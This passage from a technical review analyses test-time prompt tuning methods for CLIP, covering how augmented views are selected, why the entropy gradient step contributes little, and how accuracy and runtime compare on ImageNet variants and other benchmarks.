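They conclude that adaptation depends more on the information in the views than on optimization. That is clearly true of TPS, which gets almost all of its gain from the first step. For TPT, however, the 20 steps add slightly more than the extra views do, raising accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%. They take 15 times the computing time, although ten steps already give 56.0%. TPT's accuracy also depends on the learning rate, and ranged from 47.4%, just below zero-shot CLIP, to 52.7% across the rates tested.

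The gains from adding views and from filtering them overlap. They add up to 6.8 points, but TPT with one step is only 4.2 points above zero-shot CLIP's 47.9%. Filtering helps less when there are few views to choose from, and extra views help less when the bad ones are kept. TPT reaches 49.1% when it keeps all 64 views. These gains also depend on the gradient step, because TPT classifies the original image and the views affect its answer only through that step.

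The exact measure of confidence matters less. Selecting views by their highest class probability instead of their entropy lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for TPT and 1.6 points for TPS. Several other training objectives also improved on zero-shot CLIP, though none did better than entropy.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues used the labels to select only views that CLIP classified correctly, then ran TPT without resetting the prompt. Ordinary TPT collapses without resets, but this version averaged about 62% accuracy over the stream. It still averaged 60% when misclassified views replaced a fifth of the correct ones. When they replaced half, accuracy fell to about 4%. No operator could select views this way, because it requires the labels, but the result shows that TPT's weakness lies in the views it learns from, since the same update rule is stable when most of them are classified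 correctly.

### The three stages measured separately

Sukumar and Thayasiyam stored the image vectors of 64 views per image and reused them in every comparison, so that random differences between crops could not affect the results. On ImageNet-A, they measured these contributions:

| Stage | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Selecting the confident views | 18.94 points |
| Combining the selected views | 2.13 points |
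| Gradient step on the prompt | −0.03 points |

The first gain, 18.94 points, looks large partly because it starts from a low baseline. The paper reports 59.6% for entropy selection, which puts the baseline at about 41%, and a figure caption similarly mentions a rise from 40% to 59%. Zero-shot CLIP gets 47.9% from the original image alone, so about seven of the 19 points only repair the harm done by using unselected crops, and about twelve are a gain over plain CLIP.

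Unselected views do not always do this much harm, since ordinary mean-shift with equal weights did about as well as zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-A. How much selection contributes therefore depends on how the unselected views are made and combined.

### Why confident views barely affect the gradient

The gradient of marginal entropy helps explain why the last stage adds so little. Let $\bar p$ be the average prediction over n selected views, and $z_{ik}$ the score of class k on view i. The entropy $L = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$ depends on the average, the average depends on each view's probabilities, and those depend on the scores through the softmax:

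$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar p_c} = -(\log \bar p_c + 1), \qquad \frac{\partial \bar p_c}{\partial p_{ic}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_{ic}}{\partial z_{ik}} = p_{ic}\big(\mathbb{1}[c=k] - p_{ik}\big)$$

Multiplying the three and summing over the classes gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ik}} = \frac{1}{n}\,p_{ik}\Big(\log \bar p_k - \sum_c p_{ic}\log \bar p_c\Big)$$

The constant 1 cancels because a view's probabilities always add up to one. This is the push $\Phi_{ik}$ from the worked example for TPT. For the same reason, $\log \bar p_k$ equals $\sum_c p_{ic}\log\bar p_k$, so the push can also be written as a sum over pairs of classes:

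$$\Phi_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c p_{ik}\,p_{ic}\,\log\frac{\bar p_k}{\bar p_c}$$

The logarithm is positive if the average prediction gives class k a higher probability than class c. The product $p_{ik}\,p_{ic}$ is large only if the view gives both classes substantial probability. If a view gives one class 100%, the product is zero for every pair of different classes, so the view contributes nothing to the gradient, whichever parameters the method tunes.

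Suppose there are six selected views and two classes, and the average prediction is 80% dog. The push on the dog score of a single view then depends on that view's own prediction:

| Probability of dog on this view | Product of the two probabilities | Push on the dog score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0023 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The step after confidence selection pushes a view toward "dog" by the same tiny amount whether the model assigns 99% probability to "cat" or to "dog". Confidence selection therefore keeps the views that contribute least to that step.

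By the same formula, a step can also make views disagree more. Suppose the average is 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% fox, and one view gives 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% dog. Before division by n, the pushes on this view's scores are +0.17 for cat, +0.05 for dog and −0.21 for fox. Cat gets the largest upward push, although the average favors dog, because the view's main alternative to cat is fox, which has an even lower probability in the average.

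AdamW moves the prompt by almost the same distance whatever the size of the gradient, so small gradients alone do not make the step ineffective. But the step's direction is poor. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured a cosine of only 0.028 between the actual step and the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the two are nearly at right angles. They therefore present the formula as an explanation of the measured change of −0.03 points, not as proof that the step has no effect.

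### The averaged prediction and the original image

Sukumar and Thayasiyam's finding that the gradient step contributes nothing is compatible with TPT beating zero-shot CLIP, because they measured the step's effect on the prediction averaged over the views. Farina and colleagues had already found that the top class of this average changes in fewer than one image in ten. TPT predicts from the original image, where the step makes a difference by moving the prediction toward the class that the views favor.

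Sukumar and Thayasiyam's advice to delete the backward pass is therefore sound only for a method that computes its prediction from the augmented views. Deleting the backward pass from TPT and changing nothing else would reduce it to zero-shot CLIP.

Results from the benchmark by Huang and colleagues fit this explanation:

| Test set | Original image, no step (zero-shot CLIP) | Original image, one step (TPT) | Vote of the views, no step (ZERO) |
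|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 52.1% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 13.3% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| OxfordPets | 88.2% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| EuroSAT | 42.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| UCF101 | 65.1% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Flowers102 | 67.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |

On ImageNet-A, TPT's accuracy after one step is about halfway between that of zero-shot CLIP and that of the vote. After twenty steps it reaches 56.1%, the same as the vote. The match may be partly luck, since ZERO kept 30% of the views in this benchmark and TPT kept 10%. On noisy images the views are misleading, and TPT again ends up about halfway between the two, which makes it less accurate than zero-shot CLIP.

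In the last two rows, human actions and flowers, TPT is more accurate than both the original image and the vote, so the step can do more than reproduce the views' vote. A small change in the prompt can switch the answer only when the top classes score close together on the original image, so TPT combines evidence from the original with evidence from the views. A weighted average of the original's prediction and the views' prediction might do the same without a gradient. Counting how often TPT's changed answers match the vote would directly test whether TPT combines the evidence this way.

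### Why MEMO seemed to need its gradient step

Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with ordinary classifiers, for which MEMO beat plain averaging on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Part of the disagreement has the same source. MEMO classifies the original image after adaptation, while plain averaging classifies distorted copies without adaptation, so the comparison changes both the adaptation and the input. On small photographs, where the distortions do little harm, the two methods perform almost equally. The error on CIFAR-10 was 7.3% with either method, and on CIFAR-10-C it was 19.6% with MEMO and 19.9% with averaging.

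The choice of prediction cannot explain the whole gain. With RVT on ImageNet-R, MEMO's error was more than five points lower than plain averaging's, and plain averaging was better than no adaptation. Some of MEMO's improvement over averaging may come from combining evidence from the original image and its augmented views, but its size suggests that updating all of RVT's weights also helped.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also tested MEMO's step, with two groups of parameters and nine learning rates. None of the 54 configurations improved the averaged prediction. This result again concerns the average, so it does not contradict the results on original images. Zhang and colleagues did not compare MEMO with the stronger baseline of averaging only the confident views.

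### Entropy on the errors that remain

If selection matters most, a better selection rule should help. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call an error reducible if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one of the 64 views gives the right class. Between 49% and 73% of all errors were reducible. They then built an oracle, a selector that uses the true label and keeps the same number of views. On ImageNet-A with ViT-B/16, it raised accuracy from 61.5% to 83.4%. No real rule could come close to this, because some of the 64 predictions will be right by luck, and the oracle can use the label to select them.

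AUC measures how well entropy ranks the views of one image. Here it is the chance that a random view the model classifies correctly has lower entropy than a random view it misclassifies. A random ranking would give 0.5.

| Images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Reducible errors | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Reducible errors, with the split-half control | 0.503 | 0.501 |

The control deals with a possible circularity. Confident views largely determine the averaged prediction, so picking images on which the average is wrong could mean picking images on which confident views happen to be wrong. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore split each image's views at random into two halves of 32. They used the first half to decide whether the image counted as a reducible error and computed the AUC on the second half only. The result hardly changed.

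The split removes coincidences that affect individual crops, but both halves come from the same picture. If close-ups of a husky's fur make CLIP confidently answer "wolf", they will do so in both halves. An image is also unlikely to become an error if entropy ranks its views well. The AUC of 0.503 fairly describes the errors that remain after entropy selection, but any selection rule would look weak if measured only on the images it got wrong.

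Entropy was still slightly useful on these images. Selecting by entropy from the second half of the views gave the right answer for 20.15% of the images, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for the oracle. This is about 4.5% of the oracle's gain over random selection. Measures of how similar a view's image vector is to those of the other views or the original had an AUC below 0.5, so the more typical views were slightly more often wrong. MTA and R-TPT rely on this kind of similarity, but Sukumar and Thayasiyam did not test MTA's own weighting and name it as the first test to add.

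Entropy doesn't measure which class a view favors. A view with 90% dog and 10% cat has the same entropy as one with 10% dog and 90% cat. To measure how much this affects accuracy, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two versions of a model to predict how much probability a view gives to the correct class. One received the view's probabilities sorted by size, and the other received them in class order. Selecting views with the second version gave 8.6 points higher accuracy on average, and it was better in all 40 combinations of dataset and encoder. Both versions learned from labels, so neither is a method for unlabelled images. The second version could learn, for instance, which classes CLIP predicts too often, which is the same bias that ADTE estimates from its stream.

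### Selecting larger crops

The software that makes the views also determines how much of the image each crop covers, between 8% and 100%. TPT and its successors don't use this number after making the crop. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked the views of each image by confidence and by area, and selected those with the highest combined rank:

$$(1-\omega)\,r_i^{\text{ent}} + \omega\,r_i^{\text{area}}$$

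With ω = 0, the rule is ordinary confidence selection. Over 15 datasets, the new rule raised average accuracy by 0.98 points, with gains on 14 of them, seven of which were statistically significant. Its advantage over Tsallis entropy at a fixed exponent was smaller, at 0.6 points, and combining the rule with a stronger entropy score added little.

The table adds zero-shot accuracies from the full test sets, so comparisons with the first column are approximate:

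| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Selection by entropy | Selection by entropy and area |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.0% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| OxfordPets | 88.3% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Caltech101 | 93.4% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| DTD | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.1% |
| Average of 15 datasets | 62.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% |

The three largest gains are on EuroSAT, OxfordPets and Caltech101, where selection by entropy alone did worse than zero-shot CLIP. A large crop is nearly the whole image, so the rule may work mostly by avoiding the damage that small crops do. Sukumar and Thayasiyam proposed two explanations, but both failed the tests they had set, and they leave the mechanism unexplained.

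The evidence for the rule is limited because the experiments used only 2,000 images per dataset, too few to detect differences below about half a point. They also used a reimplementation of the shared procedure instead of the original code of TPT, ZERO or ADTE.

A more serious problem is that Sukumar and Thayasiyam fitted the rule's two settings, ω and the number of views to keep, on labelled images from the dataset under test. They scored the rule on separate images, but an operator without labels could not choose the settings this way. They did not tune the entropy rule this way. The tuning probably favors the new rule, although an appendix describes the comparison as biased against it. Some of the gain may come from keeping a different number of views rather than from area.

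The same difficulty affects the AUC of crop area on reducible errors, a measurement meant to show in advance which datasets will benefit. The paper calls it label-free, but identifying reducible errors and correct views takes labels. The measurement's ranking of the 15 datasets had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking of their gains, and 0.88 when the two quantities came from separate halves of the images. The ranking of the gains also depends on the encoder. Over six datasets, the rankings for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 had a correlation of only 0.31, so results with one version of CLIP don't reliably predict results with another.

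### Skipping the gradient step

Jiang and colleagues found that over 90% of TPT's steps on ImageNet and EuroSAT are useless or harmful. On ImageNet, this is partly because CLIP already classifies two thirds of the images correctly, and the step cannot improve on those. This explains less of the EuroSAT result, because CLIP is wrong there more than half of the time and the step had many more chances to help.

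Zhang and colleagues had already suggested running MEMO only on images where the classifier is unsure. Jiang and colleagues found that agreement among views is a much better guide. CAS measures this agreement with a score computed from the original's predicted distribution $p_0$ and the distribution $p_i$ for each confident view:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\cos(p_i,p_0)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=\hat y_0]}{\sum_{i\in S}\cos(p_i,p_0)}$$

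Here $\hat y_i$ is the class that view i favors. CAS skips the gradient step if the score is above a threshold. The pseudocode in the same paper divides by the number of agreeing views instead, which gives a very different score. Suppose there are six confident views, with a cosine of 0.95 for each that agrees with the original and 0.50 for each that doesn't:

| Views that agree | Score from the formula | Score from the pseudocode |
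|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The pseudocode's score does not depend on how many views disagree, so the formula is presumably the intended version. But the formula gives a score of 1 whenever all views agree on the class, however much their probabilities differ, even though Jiang and colleagues added the cosines to catch such differences. This may be why the full score barely improves on a simple count of the agreeing views.

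Each score was evaluated by the chance that it ranks an image whose answer the step would not correct above one whose answer it would correct, so guessing would give 50%. With TPT, the average over the five ImageNet sets was 89.4% for CAS, 89.1% for the simple count and 60.9% for a standard confidence score. With MEMO on ImageNet-R, CAS reached 81.9% and the confidence score 51.8%. The success of CAS supports the explanation that TPT's step moves the original toward the views, which cannot change its answer if the views already agree with it.

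These are the results on ImageNet when CAS skipped 85% of the images:

| Method | Accuracy, every image adapted | Accuracy, 85% skipped | Time, every image adapted | Time, 85% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 68.88% | 69.03% | 7.76 hours | 2.55 hours |
| R-TPT | 69.36% | 69.43% | 6.73 hours | 2.40 hours |
| ZERO | 69.28% | 69.32% | 5.42 hours | 4.96 hours |

With CAS, TPT ran three times as fast. CAS cannot skip encoding and classifying the views, which took 1.65 hours, so TPT would be at most 4.7 times as fast even if CAS skipped every step it can. The threshold at which CAS skips 85% of the images depends on the dataset, and an operator would have to set it in advance to keep each prediction independent of other images.

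For the remaining 15%, the vote is already available at almost no extra cost. With ZERO's vote on those images, accuracy was 69.32%, slightly higher than the 69.03% with TPT's gradient step. (ZERO's long running time in this test must come from its implementation, since it only adds a vote to the 1.65 hours of encoding.)
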